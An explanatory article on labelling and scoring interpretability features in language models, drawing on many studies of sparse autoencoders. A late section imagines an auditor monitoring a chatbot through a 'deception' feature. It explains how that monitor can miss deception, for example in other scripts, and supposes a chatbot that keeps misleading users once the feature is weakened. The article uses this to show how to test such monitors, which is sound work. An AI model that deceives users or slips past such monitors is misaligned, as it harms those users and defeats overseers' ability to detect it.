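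In other cases the experts could see that the animation was changing something, but couldn't clearly describe the change or make sense of it. Lang and colleagues don't say how many factors were like this. The automatic search had produced 42 factors, and the panel discussed only 15. One expert in each field had chosen these in advance, partly because the change was clear and looked physiologically plausible. The panel's success with them is therefore weak evidence of how many of the 42 a clinician could label.

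Even a written label can be wrong. The paper's results section links darker, overexposed chest X-rays to the prediction "abnormal", but its abstract calls the same factor "underexposure". The mistake is easy to make because more exposure darkens an X-ray but brightens an ordinary photograph. Anyone who relied on the abstract would look for the problem in the wrong images.

### Testing a shared reading

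People who independently choose the same label have probably seen the same thing in the display, but they may still be wrong about the factor. One of Chang and colleagues' topics had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" as its five most probable words. Asked to find an added word that did not belong to the topic, seven out of eight people picked "taxis". Their agreement was far beyond chance, and they evidently all read the topic as politics, but "taxis" did belong to it.

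People who are all shown the same examples can agree on the wrong label. If a neuron responds to darkness, but the examples that activate it most strongly all include candles, thirty people might independently label it "candles". Asking thirty more would make the label look more reliable without correcting it. Showing different examples, including some that activate the neuron only weakly, would help more.

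The set-completion task in De Santis and colleagues' study partly tests whether people understand a concept, because they have to apply their interpretation to a new image. But the wrong answers come from the classifier's other concepts, so a rough interpretation is often enough to choose correctly. In one question, the four images show corals and the correct answer is another coral. A person who thought the concept was "underwater scenes" could also choose it, as long as no other option was underwater.

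As with "candles" and "darkness", a sharper test is to measure how the factor responds to inputs that fit only one of the competing labels. For the black bird question, these could be a white bird and a black dog. The people who proposed the labels should write down their predictions before seeing the result, as the medical experts in effect did with the corneal arcus.

SAEfarer's test box lets users do this with text. A user who wonders whether the label "nuclear weapons" is too narrow can enter one passage about warheads and another about an ordinary artillery attack, then compare the activations. The passages should be similar in length and style, since the surrounding words can also change the activation.

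## Labels written and scored by language models

The students who tried SAEfarer could look closely at only a few features in two hours, but dictionaries hold tens of thousands to millions of them. At three minutes per feature, labelling a million would take one person about 25 years of full-time work, so researchers now leave most of the labelling to language models.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method for single neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023). GPT-4 read texts on which a neuron was active, wrote a short description, and then tried to predict the neuron's activations from that description. OpenAI released labels and scores for every neuron in GPT-2 and called the labels imperfect. Later that year, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether the neurons were active on all texts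 about the labelled concept and on no others, and found high error rates even for the labels with the highest confidence.

Sparse autoencoder features tend to have fewer meanings than neurons, which makes them easier to label, but there are far more of them. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes free labelling software, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the model Llama 3.1, down from about $200,000 with earlier methods.

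### Writing a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the procedure that most later work follows. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a network and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens, and listed how strongly the feature activated on each. A language model, the explainer, read the excerpts and wrote a label. In a second prompt, they gave a language model only the label and some new texts, and asked it to judge which texts activate the feature.

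Some features are active too rarely to be labelled and scored. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens, and 30% were active fewer than 200 times. Features that depend on a long passage are also likely to get poor labels, because the explainer receives only 32 tokens at a time.

The choice of excerpts affects the labels that models write, much as it affects the labels that people write. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only the strongest examples, the labels were often concise but missed the weaker uses. When they sampled evenly across the range of strengths, the labels were sometimes too broad to mean much.

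*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete example. The explainer saw 15 excerpts in which a feature responded to "round" (activation 55.5 in an excerpt about a bowl), "circular" (up to 55) and, more weakly, "cylindrical" (16.75). It wrote the label "words describing round or circular shapes", followed by a list of such words. The judge then received 15 new texts, including one about the eleventh round of a racing series, where "round" doesn't refer to a shape.

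### Three labels and ten texts

The table below lists ten such texts, with invented activations. The last three columns show which texts a careful judge would pick for each of three labels.

| Text | Activation | "round shapes" | "the word 'circular'" | "shapes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a circular crater | 50 | yes | yes | yes |
| two round holes | 45 | yes | no | yes |
| a circular silver dial | 50 | yes | yes | yes |
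| a round bowl | 55 | yes | no | yes |
| a cylindrical tube | 15 | yes | no | yes |
| a square tablecloth | 0 | no | no | yes |
| the eleventh round of the championship | 0 | no | no | no |
| the bank changed its rates | 0 | no | no | no |
| offices in India and Japan | 0 | no | no | no |
| she told the truth | 0 | no | no | no |

Detection scores the judge's yes-or-no answers. "Round shapes" gets all ten right, "the word 'circular'" gets seven, and "shapes" gets nine.

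In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced, the judge predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each word, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. If each text contributes one word, and the judge predicts 1 for every "yes" and 0 for every "no", the correlations are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.74. Even the best label scores below 1, because it doesn't indicate that "cylindrical" has a weaker effect. Simulation takes a lot of compute, since the judge has to make a prediction for every word. Paulo and colleagues argue that for sparse features, whether the feature is active at all matters more than how strongly it is active.

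In fuzzing, the judge receives texts with certain words marked and decides whether the marks are in the right place. For this feature, a mark on "round" in "two round holes" is correct, and a mark on "holes" is not. A label such as "the words 'round' and 'circular'" can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection, because a judge that takes it literally will also pick the text about the championship.

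Another test works in the opposite direction. A language model writes new texts that fit the label, and the researchers run them through the network. For the label "shapes", the model might write about a square window, a triangular flag, a star-shaped badge, a hexagonal tile and a round table, but only the text about the table would activate the feature.

How much this lowers the label's score depends on the scoring rule. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) only checks whether the average activation is higher on these texts than on neutral ones. If the table gives an activation of 50, the averages are 10 and 0, so "shapes" passes. The clarity score in *FADE* (2025) instead rescales the area under the ROC curve so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. If the feature is inactive on all the comparison texts, "shapes" scores only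 0.2.

### Too broad or too narrow

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) explains that scoring a label by generating texts from it penalises labels that are too broad, because many of the texts won't activate the feature. A label that is too narrow can still get full marks. If a feature responds to more than the word "circular" but is labelled "circular", every text generated from the label will activate it. The paper adds that detection and fuzzing penalise narrow labels, which miss real activations, but are lenient towards broad ones.

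The scoring is lenient because of how researchers choose the inactive texts. They usually draw them at random, and few random texts mention shapes. "Shapes" lost a point on detection only because one inactive text mentioned a square tablecloth. With another random text in place of that one, "shapes" would have scored as well as the correct label on both detection and simulation.

*FADE* also scores labels on ordinary texts that a language model has rated for the concept. Responsiveness measures whether texts that contain the concept activate the feature more than other texts do, and purity measures whether strong activations occur only on texts that contain it. Boggust and colleagues group both with detection, as scores that mainly penalize narrow labels. But in one of *FADE*'s examples, a label that was too broad scored low on both. The effect probably depends on how broad the label is,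 since a very broad label will match many ordinary texts that leave the feature inactive. Low purity can also mean that the label is right about the feature's main concept but the feature also has other meanings.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a label is too narrow or too broad. A language model writes some texts that fit the label and some near misses that fall just outside it. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of fitting texts that activate the feature and the share of near misses that don't. For example, the label "the word 'circular'" would be too narrow if the feature also responded to near misses about a round plate and a round mirror. If all the fitting texts activated the feature and the other three of five near misses did not, the shares would be 1 and 0.6, and the score would be 0.75. The label "shapes" would be too broad if only 0.2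 of the fitting texts activated the feature. Even if none of the near misses did, the score would be 0.33.

### Labels for what a feature does

All these scores concern the inputs that activate a feature. A label can also describe how strengthening the feature changes the text the network generates. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words about reputation. No simple description of its inputs worked well, and its detection score was only 0.6.

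Their intervention score compares text written with and without the change:

S = average of [log p(label | changed text) − log p(label | unchanged text)]

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to the label after reading the text. If the change raises this probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the gain is log 10, or about 2.3. Gains are comparable only between changes of equal strength, because a strong enough change makes any model repeat a few words, which are easy to describe.

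*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* strengthens the labelled feature in one set of outputs and an unrelated feature in another, then checks whether the label fits the first set better.

The inputs that activate a feature often differ from the outputs it promotes. Liu and colleagues found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that responds to the word "tourism" and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. The label "tourism" would score well on detection, but someone who strengthened the feature might not expect place names.

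### Directories, structured labels and agents

Many people first see these labels on Neuronpedia, an online directory that shows a feature's activating examples beside its automatic labels. For each layer of Gemma-2-2B that Liu and colleagues studied, the examples come from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens. The labels come from several methods. Boggust and colleagues describe one, based on Bills and colleagues' prompt, that gives the explainer the five strongest examples as lists of tokens and activations. Another, based on Paulo and colleagues' prompt, gives it 20 examples as normal text with the active words marked. Some methods also use the words that the feature promotes. Because the methods differ, a user needs to know which one produced a label before comparing it with another.

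Ordinary language also adds variation to the labels. Boggust and colleagues instead have the explainer write in a small formal language called semantic regexes. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches all forms of a word, and a "field" matches a category, such as colours. The explainer can put these in sequence or restrict them to a context. For example, it labels a feature for times like "5 p.m." as the field "time" followed by the symbol "p.m.".

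To test consistency, they labelled the same GPT-2 features five times from different random examples. The structured labels were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the two Neuronpedia methods. Exact matching favours a restricted language, because differently worded sentences can mean the same thing. The structured labels scored about as well as ordinary labels.

They also gave 24 AI experts the labels for 12 features. For each feature, the experts wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. The experts did as well or better with the structured labels for nine of the features. One ordinary label described "expected to" as indicating anticipation about the future, so a participant wrongly thought that merely mentioning the phrase would not activate the feature. But the structured labels were sometimes too brief. For a feature that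 responds to weekdays in full sentences, the field "days of the week" led many people to write just "Monday", which activated it only slightly.

Other recent systems test a label before settling on it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes agents that propose competing labels and write prompts to tell them apart, which gave better labels than a single attempt. The agents automate the "candles" or "darkness" test from the traffic light example.

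Liu and colleagues' agent, DAFI, writes separate descriptions of what triggers a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. If a description fails its test, the agent revises it or collects more evidence, for up to ten rounds. On 250 features of Gemma-2-2B, the share whose descriptions passed all the tests rose from 8% at the first attempt to 80% at the end. The agent keeps the version that did best on these same tests, so the 80% figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

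For 215 of the features, the descriptions of both the trigger and the effect passed. In 70.7% of these cases, the two descriptions expressed different concepts. The concepts were usually recognisably linked, as with tourism and destinations, but 7% had no such link. One feature responded to "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst".

DAFI uses about 758,000 tokens per feature, compared with about 1,300 tokens in the 40 excerpts that Paulo and colleagues show their explainer. An agent like DAFI is practical for a few dozen important features, but hardly for a whole dictionary.

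### How repeatable the scores are

A label's score also depends on decisions that have nothing to do with the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 features per experiment in two language models. It varied the collection of texts, the random sample of examples, the explainer and the wording of the label, one at a time. Together, these decisions accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did, for all four scores tested. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%.

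They measured reliability as the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between features, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor. The table gives this share for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

| | New random sample | Different explainer | Reworded label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.86 / 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.93 |
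| Fuzzing | 0.35 / 0.16 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Detection scores were the most stable overall, while fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording changed. Averages over many features were much more stable than the scores of single features. On simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features from one random sample overlapped with the ten from another about as much as expected by chance. Anyone who uses these scores to pick individual features should repeat the test with new examples.

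Small test sets are one likely reason. The version in *SAEBench*, a widely used collection of tests (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), gives the judge 14 texts per feature, 10 random and 4 chosen for their activations. One mistake changes the score by about 7 percentage points. If the feature is inactive on all 10 random texts, a judge that always answers "inactive" scores 71%.

### Agreement between machine and human judges

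Jin and colleagues had three people read the examples for 30 features, write their own descriptions, and predict which of 15 new texts would activate each feature, making 450 predictions each. On average, their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time. The agreement is impressive even though many of the texts were easy.

Agreement on the resulting scores was weaker. The correlation between human and machine scores averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators. When most features score close to the maximum, a few different answers can change their order. A machine judge therefore seems a good substitute for a person when estimating the average quality of a dictionary's labels, but less dependable for ranking individual features.

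Liu and colleagues tested a different judgment, whether DAFI's explanation of how a feature's trigger relates to its effect was plausible. Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders rated 40 features without seeing the machine's scores. Their pass-or-fail decisions matched the machine's for 95.0% and 92.5% of the features, and each other's for 92.5%. However, they agreed only 70% of the time on whether trigger and effect were the same concept, related concepts or unconnected. The finding that 70.7% of features have different triggers and effects depends on this classification, so the exact figure is uncertain.

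People can also use machine-written labels directly. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read the labels of 30 features from a medical search system, each paired with one passage, and rated how likely the feature was to be active in that passage. Their averaged ratings were right for 27 of the 30 passages. All three errors were missed activations, as one would expect if the labels were slightly too narrow. The 30 features came from the 60 with the best automatic scores, so typical labels would probably do worse.

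### Features from random networks

If people and machines can both predict a feature from its label, it is tempting to conclude that the feature is something the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by labelling features from networks that had learned nothing. They used the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

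- the normal trained network
- a network whose weights were all random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same kind of random network, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token at the input and output)
- the network as it was before its first training step
- a control, in which the trained network received a new random vector every time a token occurred

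They trained TopK autoencoders on several layers of each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and judged them, mainly by fuzzing. On the largest model, the curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Detection gave similar results. On the smallest model, the random networks did worse relative to the trained ones. Changing the dictionary size, the number of active features or the amount of training data made little difference to the comparison.

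Here the autoencoder is fully trained and the network is random, unlike with Korznikov and colleagues' frozen dictionaries, where the network was trained and parts of the autoencoder were random.

The examples show how a random network can score well. One feature from an untrained network was active on the word "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers, papers to proofread or vehicle papers, and its label correctly named the word. Other features responded to "small" or "tasks". But a feature that was strongest on "Stark" (in Starkville, "Stark Raving" and Tony Stark) got a poor label, about people or entities with authority over something.

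Even a random network gives "papers" the same starting vector each time, and the later layers do not erase it. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with an input x = Dz, where only a few entries of z are non-zero. Multiplying x by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves z just as sparse, so an autoencoder can still find it. They also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, but left open which effect matters more. In the control, "papers" has no consistent vector for the autoencoder to find.

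Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to only one token. It rose in the deeper layers of trained networks but stayed low in random networks, where features that responded to many tokens generally had worse label scores. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels, a difference that the average label score does not show.

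Heap and colleagues tested one family of models with one explainer, and they do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. Earlier work they cite found that label scores differed between trained and random single-layer networks.

### Tests that do separate them

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with more kinds of test. They trained TopK autoencoders with about 16,000 features on one layer of Pythia-1B, in both its untrained and trained versions. On the detection test, labels for the trained network scored only slightly higher than labels for the untrained one.

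Tests based on annotated concepts showed a much larger difference between the trained and random networks. In one, a probe had to recognise a profession, a language or the topic of an article from a few features. In another, the researchers trained a classifier on male professors and female nurses, so that it relied partly on gender, and then removed the features most related to gender to see whether it recognised the professions better. The trained network did clearly better on both tests. Features from the random network were about as useful as single entries of its activations, or worse.

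Part of this gap comes from the networks themselves. A probe given the whole activation was 94% accurate on the trained network and 84% on the random one, so the trained network had more for an autoencoder to find. One test, which measures whether removing the features for one concept harms only that concept's probe, favoured the random network, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that this test is misleading when the probes start from such different accuracies. The result for probes with a few features is more reliable, because Chanin's criticism of tests that remove features does not apply to it.

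Label scores are more informative when used to compare sets of directions in the same network. On Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features had consistently and significantly higher label scores than neurons, principal components or single entries of the activation. The score can therefore show that one set of directions is easier to describe than another, but not that the network learned those directions.

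A higher label score does not always mean a better dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues found that label scores generally rose as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while most types of autoencoder got worse at separating concepts. Scores probably rose because larger dictionaries have narrower features, which are easier to describe.

### What a high score establishes

A high detection score shows that a reader of the label can usually tell texts that activate the feature from mostly unrelated ones. This helps people search a feature dictionary or find examples. The score does not show that the label is neither too broad nor too narrow, that the feature has the effect its label suggests, or that the network learned the concept during training.

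Each of these needs its own evidence. Examples that almost fit the label test the boundaries, and strengthening the feature tests the effect. To test the last, a user can compare the feature with a simple rule based on a word. A feature that responds to "round" in both "a round bowl" and "the eleventh round" may only recognise the word, as features in a random network do. A feature that responds to "round", "circular" and "cylindrical" but not to "the eleventh round" must reflect something about meaning, which is much harder to get from random weights.

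## How a plausible label can mislead

### One label for many features

A label such as "plural nouns" can accurately describe a feature without distinguishing it from many others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand, and found only 235 distinct labels. About 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 of them were labelled "plural nouns".

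McCann measures the problem in bits. Picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.50 bits, since each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates. If n features share a label, someone who has read it still needs log₂ n bits to find the right one. The average over all the features is

H = Σ (n/722) log₂ n

with one term for each label. The 129 features with a label of their own add nothing. "Plural nouns" adds (101/722) × 6.66 ≈ 0.93, almost a third of the total, which is 2.85 bits. The labels therefore supply 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of what is needed. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to about seven equally likely candidates.

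Other dictionaries probably have less overlap than this, because these features come largely from research on subject-verb agreement in models. The fifteen most common labels, which cover 45% of the features, all concern grammatical number or gender. The features also come from many parts of the two networks, and those labelled "plural nouns" are spread over 18 combinations of layer and component. A network that passes information about plurals from layer to layer might well have a "plural nouns" feature in each layer, and a user who knows the layer can already tell these features apart.

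However, McCann counts only identical labels, and automatic labels often differ only in wording. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found more than 150 features with "coffee" in their labels across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but only three with exactly the same label. Five of the coffee features were in a single layer, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". They chose a set of ten terms to suit each of the five labels and tested all five features on every set. The feature with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five sets, so a user could not rely on the labels to choose between the features.

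McCann proposes a discrimination score to test this. For each labelled feature, one finds its neighbours, which are the features active on the most similar texts. One then draws pairs of texts for each neighbour, in which one text activates only the labelled feature and the other activates only the neighbour. A judge reads the label and estimates how likely each text is to activate the labelled feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that does activate it gets the higher estimate.

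Suppose one feature responds to plural nouns in scientific writing and its neighbour to plural nouns in recipes. If the label is "plural nouns", the judge has no reason to prefer the scientific text over the recipe, so the score should be about 0.5. With the label "plural nouns in scientific writing", the score should be close to 1. Eight neighbours with four pairs each would require 32 comparisons per feature. McCann has not yet tried the score on real labels.

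McCann's alternative, which takes less work, is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This seems too crude, because it would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101 even if the label were perfect for all 101 features, and changing a single word in the label would avoid the penalty.

### The same sentence in another script

A label can also be accurate for familiar texts but fail on others with the same meaning. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Software can losslessly convert a sentence from one script to the other, changing its letters but not its language, wording or meaning.

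Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, added a paraphrase of each, and had native speakers check the paraphrases. Karne ran them all through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which features were active on the last token. To find features that follow meaning, Karne kept those active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, since the two share only their content. The labels came from Neuronpedia, and a language model removed any that described spelling, script or a particular language.

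If a label such as "diseases and conditions" fully describes the feature, the feature should also be active on other versions of the same sentence. The table shows how often it was inactive on them.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
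| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the features missed Serbian sentences 30.1% of the time on average, about four times as often as reworded English ones. Part of this gap arises because Karne chose features that were already active on English and Russian versions of the sentence. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts does not have this problem. Miss rates for Cyrillic and Latin were almost equal in layer 16, but in layer 53 the Cyrillic rate was 1.35 times the Latin rate.

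Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text a model has seen most. Serbian makes up only about 0.2% of web pages, and most Serbian text online is probably in Latin script. The results fit this explanation, but Karne could not test it directly.

A plausible label can mislead because the user who writes it sees only a few examples of the feature activating. If those examples are all in English, the user cannot tell whether the feature activates in every language or only in English. Scoring the label on more English texts does not reveal the difference either.

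Some of the misses have another cause. Karne examined 60 of them by hand and found that 92% of the labels described the feature's strongest examples at least partly, but only 58% of the missed sentences contained the labelled concept even partly. In the rest, the feature must have responded to something in the English and Russian versions that the label left out. Karne recorded only the last token, so a feature could also have been active earlier in the sentence. A related feature could also have taken its place. The miss rates therefore do not show how often Gemma fails to understand Serbian.

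Karne suggests taking the examples for labelling from several languages, or flagging features that respond inconsistently to translations, but has not tested either. Some labels do apply in other languages. One of the coffee features Ronge and colleagues studied was also active on coffee terms in German and Japanese.

### Coffee and coffins

Another feature, in layer 29, has the label "references to coffee" but is also active on "coffin". It apparently responds to "coff", a token that Llama uses to build both words. When Ronge and colleagues greatly weakened the feature and gave Llama the start of a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The model could still write about the object, so the feature seems to concern the spelling.

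A feature labelled as about Morocco also responded to "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", also responded to exposure in photography.

A plausible label can mislead by naming a familiar concept when the feature responds only to a string of letters or a single word. For example, a feature labelled "coffee" might respond to the letters "coff". Random test texts are unlikely to mention a coffin, so the test needs words that fit only one of the two readings, such as "espresso", which fits the concept, and "coffin", which fits the letters.

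Some misleading labels are easy to catch. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labelled as about climate change that was active on almost 97% of tokens. A user could discover this by checking how often the feature is active. Another feature, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", responded to phrases such as "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" alone. A user could discover this by testing a word with and without its usual context.

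Ronge and colleagues selected their examples, so the examples cannot show how common misleading labels are. They also found labels that held up well, including one for expressions of regret and sadness.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Researchers often test new labelling methods by treating published labels as the correct answers, so a poor published label can make a better new one look wrong. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to label its own features. They inserted a feature's direction into the prompt as if it were a word, and trained the model to produce Neuronpedia's label for that feature. A second language model then judged how closely the first model's labels for new features matched Neuronpedia's.

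Li and colleagues examined 100 labels that received the lowest possible score. Only about 27% were clear errors by the trained model. In 43.5%, the Neuronpedia label was wrong or ambiguous. The judge was mistaken in 11%, and the other 18% concerned features that are active too rarely to describe well.

For example, one feature responds to phrases such as "rather than". Its Neuronpedia label describes technical terms related to computation, perhaps because the examples happened to come from technical texts. The trained model correctly wrote that the feature responds to phrases expressing comparisons or contrasts, but received a score of zero.

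The 43.5% applies only to the worst disagreements, so it does not mean nearly half of Neuronpedia's labels are wrong. But the trained model's labels also did slightly better on simulation, with an average correlation of 0.45 against 0.43 for Neuronpedia's. When two labels disagree, it makes sense to check the feature's examples before deciding which label to correct.

### When strengthening tennis produces soccer

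A label based on inputs can be a poor guide to a feature's effect, as with the "tourism" feature that promoted the names of destinations. Ronge and colleagues gave Llama the prompt "My favorite sport is" and strengthened a feature labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms". The unchanged model wrote about baseball. It wrote about soccer and basketball when the feature was strengthened a little, and about tennis only when the feature was strengthened more.

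A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and strengthening the feature further never produced a pigeon. A feature for the health effects of coffee changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee at a strength of 5, but at 6 and 8 tea came first in the answer. At 8, the grammar was also beginning to break down.

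These results come from single completions with a fixed seed, so the change from baseball to soccer may have little to do with tennis. Any small disturbance might have caused it. Strengthening an unrelated feature by the same amount, over many completions, would test this.

Ronge and colleagues also cite a finding by Anthropic that a feature's activation predicts relatively poorly how much removing the feature changes the output. An estimate that accounts for the feature's connection to the output predicts this much better. They conclude that researchers should pay more attention to what features do and less to what activates them. This advice makes sense for anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour.

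### A warning from factor analysis

Statisticians knew the risks of naming factors long before sparse autoencoders existed. Factor analysis summarises many measurements with a few factors, and an analyst then names each factor after the measurements most closely related to it. *Latent Variables*, a set of course notes, uses the term "naming fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a factor is the concept someone associated with it.

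Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, illustrated the problem with a real calculation attributed to a fictional analyst, who had 63 rectangular metal blocks and 11 measurements of each, such as volume, weight and surface area. Five quantities determine all the others: length, width, thickness, density and cost per pound. A standard analysis (principal components followed by a rotation) returned three factors, which accounted for 90.7% of the variance. The analyst named them "compactness", "intensity" and "shortness".

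An analyst who relied on these reasonable-sounding names would not learn that five simple quantities explain everything. "Intensity" combines density with cost per pound, because the denser metals in the collection tended to cost more. Using four factors instead of three roughly separated length, width and thickness, but still combined density with cost.

Armstrong's data also show why a name can fail on new examples. A very thin block can have the same surface area as a cube but a much smaller volume. In the original collection, however, volume and surface area had a correlation of 0.969, so an analyst might conclude that they measure the same thing, and nothing in the collection would reveal the mistake.

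Preacher and MacCallum later replied to Armstrong by recommending more careful methods than the routine one his analyst used. Those methods may recover better factors, but they do not test whether the factors are named correctly. Armstrong advised writing down in advance which factors a theory predicts, so that the results can count for or against the theory. An abstract in *Biostatistics Weekly Seminar* proposes statistical tests of the assumption that a factor corresponds to a single real cause, and these tests can often reject it.

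### Finding the source of a bad label

When a label fails, someone has to decide whether to rewrite it or to distrust the feature itself. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe a system that helps experts make this decision. It collects labels for each feature from three different language models, along with three scores for each label. The expert then works through three questions:

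- Do two similar features divide one concept in an arbitrary way?
- If not, do the labels match the examples that activate the feature?
- If they don't match, did the labels miss a pattern in the wording, did they miss a pattern in the topic or tone, or do the examples have no pattern at all?

Answering the first question reveals faults that can't be found by examining features one at a time. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Both labels were accurate, so only an expert who compared the two features would notice the exception.

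Three experts each spent about two hours using DECODE on a dictionary of 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. Each judged between 138 and 168 features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. For all three experts, about half of the features were classed as well explained, and 43% to 46% as having no coherent pattern. If this is right, most bad labels come from the autoencoder, so better prompts for the labelling models would not fix them.

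However, these percentages depend mostly on the classifier, which was not very accurate. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, which one of the researchers had labelled with help from a language model. The experts' own judgments had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65, averaged over the five possible diagnoses, while the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. Kim and colleagues argue that the main finding is still reliable because all three experts arrived at it. But the experts had the same training and used the same kind of classifier, so they could have made the same errors.

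When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with fixed cut-offs on label scores, the system recognised only 10% of the features without a pattern and classified 58% of them as well explained. In the experts' sessions, it recognised 67% to 87%. The cut-off was lenient, since a label could pass with an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A stricter cut-off might have done better.

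The order in which people look at the evidence also matters. One expert read the labels first, saw "missing", found few matches in the examples and rejected the label. The expert later changed the decision after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". This happened with three features. The other two experts looked at the examples first and did not have this problem.

### Relying on a feature labelled "deception"

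Suppose an auditor monitors a chatbot with a feature labelled "deception" that has a high detection score. The label describes texts that activate the feature, which may be news reports about fraud or stories about liars. The feature may not be active when the chatbot itself misleads someone. To find out, the auditor needs conversations in which the chatbot is known to have misled someone. The test should also include honest conversations about lying, such as a summary of *Othello*, and phrases like "deceptively simple", in case the feature responds to the topic of deception or the spelling of the word.

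A high score on a test with equal numbers of honest and deceptive messages can also mislead. Suppose the feature is active on every deceptive message and on 1% of honest ones. It would be 99.5% accurate on that test. But if only one message in 1,000 is deceptive, the feature will be active on about ten honest messages for every deceptive one.

The auditor should translate the test conversations into every language and script the chatbot's users write in. If the feature behaved like the average one in layer 53 of Karne's study, it would miss 73 of 1,000 reworded English messages and 346 of 1,000 in Serbian Cyrillic, so an inactive feature would be much weaker evidence of honesty in Serbian Cyrillic than in English.

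Users would also be wise to search the dictionary for related labels, such as "lying", "fraud" and "pretending", and to monitor those features together. Any report should give each feature's layer and number along with its label, so that others can check the same feature.

An auditor who wants to reduce deception by weakening the feature needs to test the chatbot's behaviour separately. Llama stopped writing "coffin" and wrote about a casket instead. A chatbot might likewise stop mentioning deception but continue to mislead its users.

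## Factors that match no human category

A user can fix many misleading labels by rewriting them, for example by changing "references to coffee" to "words containing 'coff'". Rewriting does not help when no category that people use covers the same inputs as the factor. Such a factor can be a poor version of a familiar category or a good version of one that nobody has learned yet.

### Blends of several concepts

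A factor may combine properties that people treat as separate. Armstrong's "intensity", for example, merged a metal's density with its cost.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates how blends arise with an imagined person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk from the same window every day. If this person could use only a few words, the word "sidewalktree" would save space. But to describe a tree standing alone, they would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to subtract the sidewalk. A blend therefore saves space only while its parts rarely occur separately.

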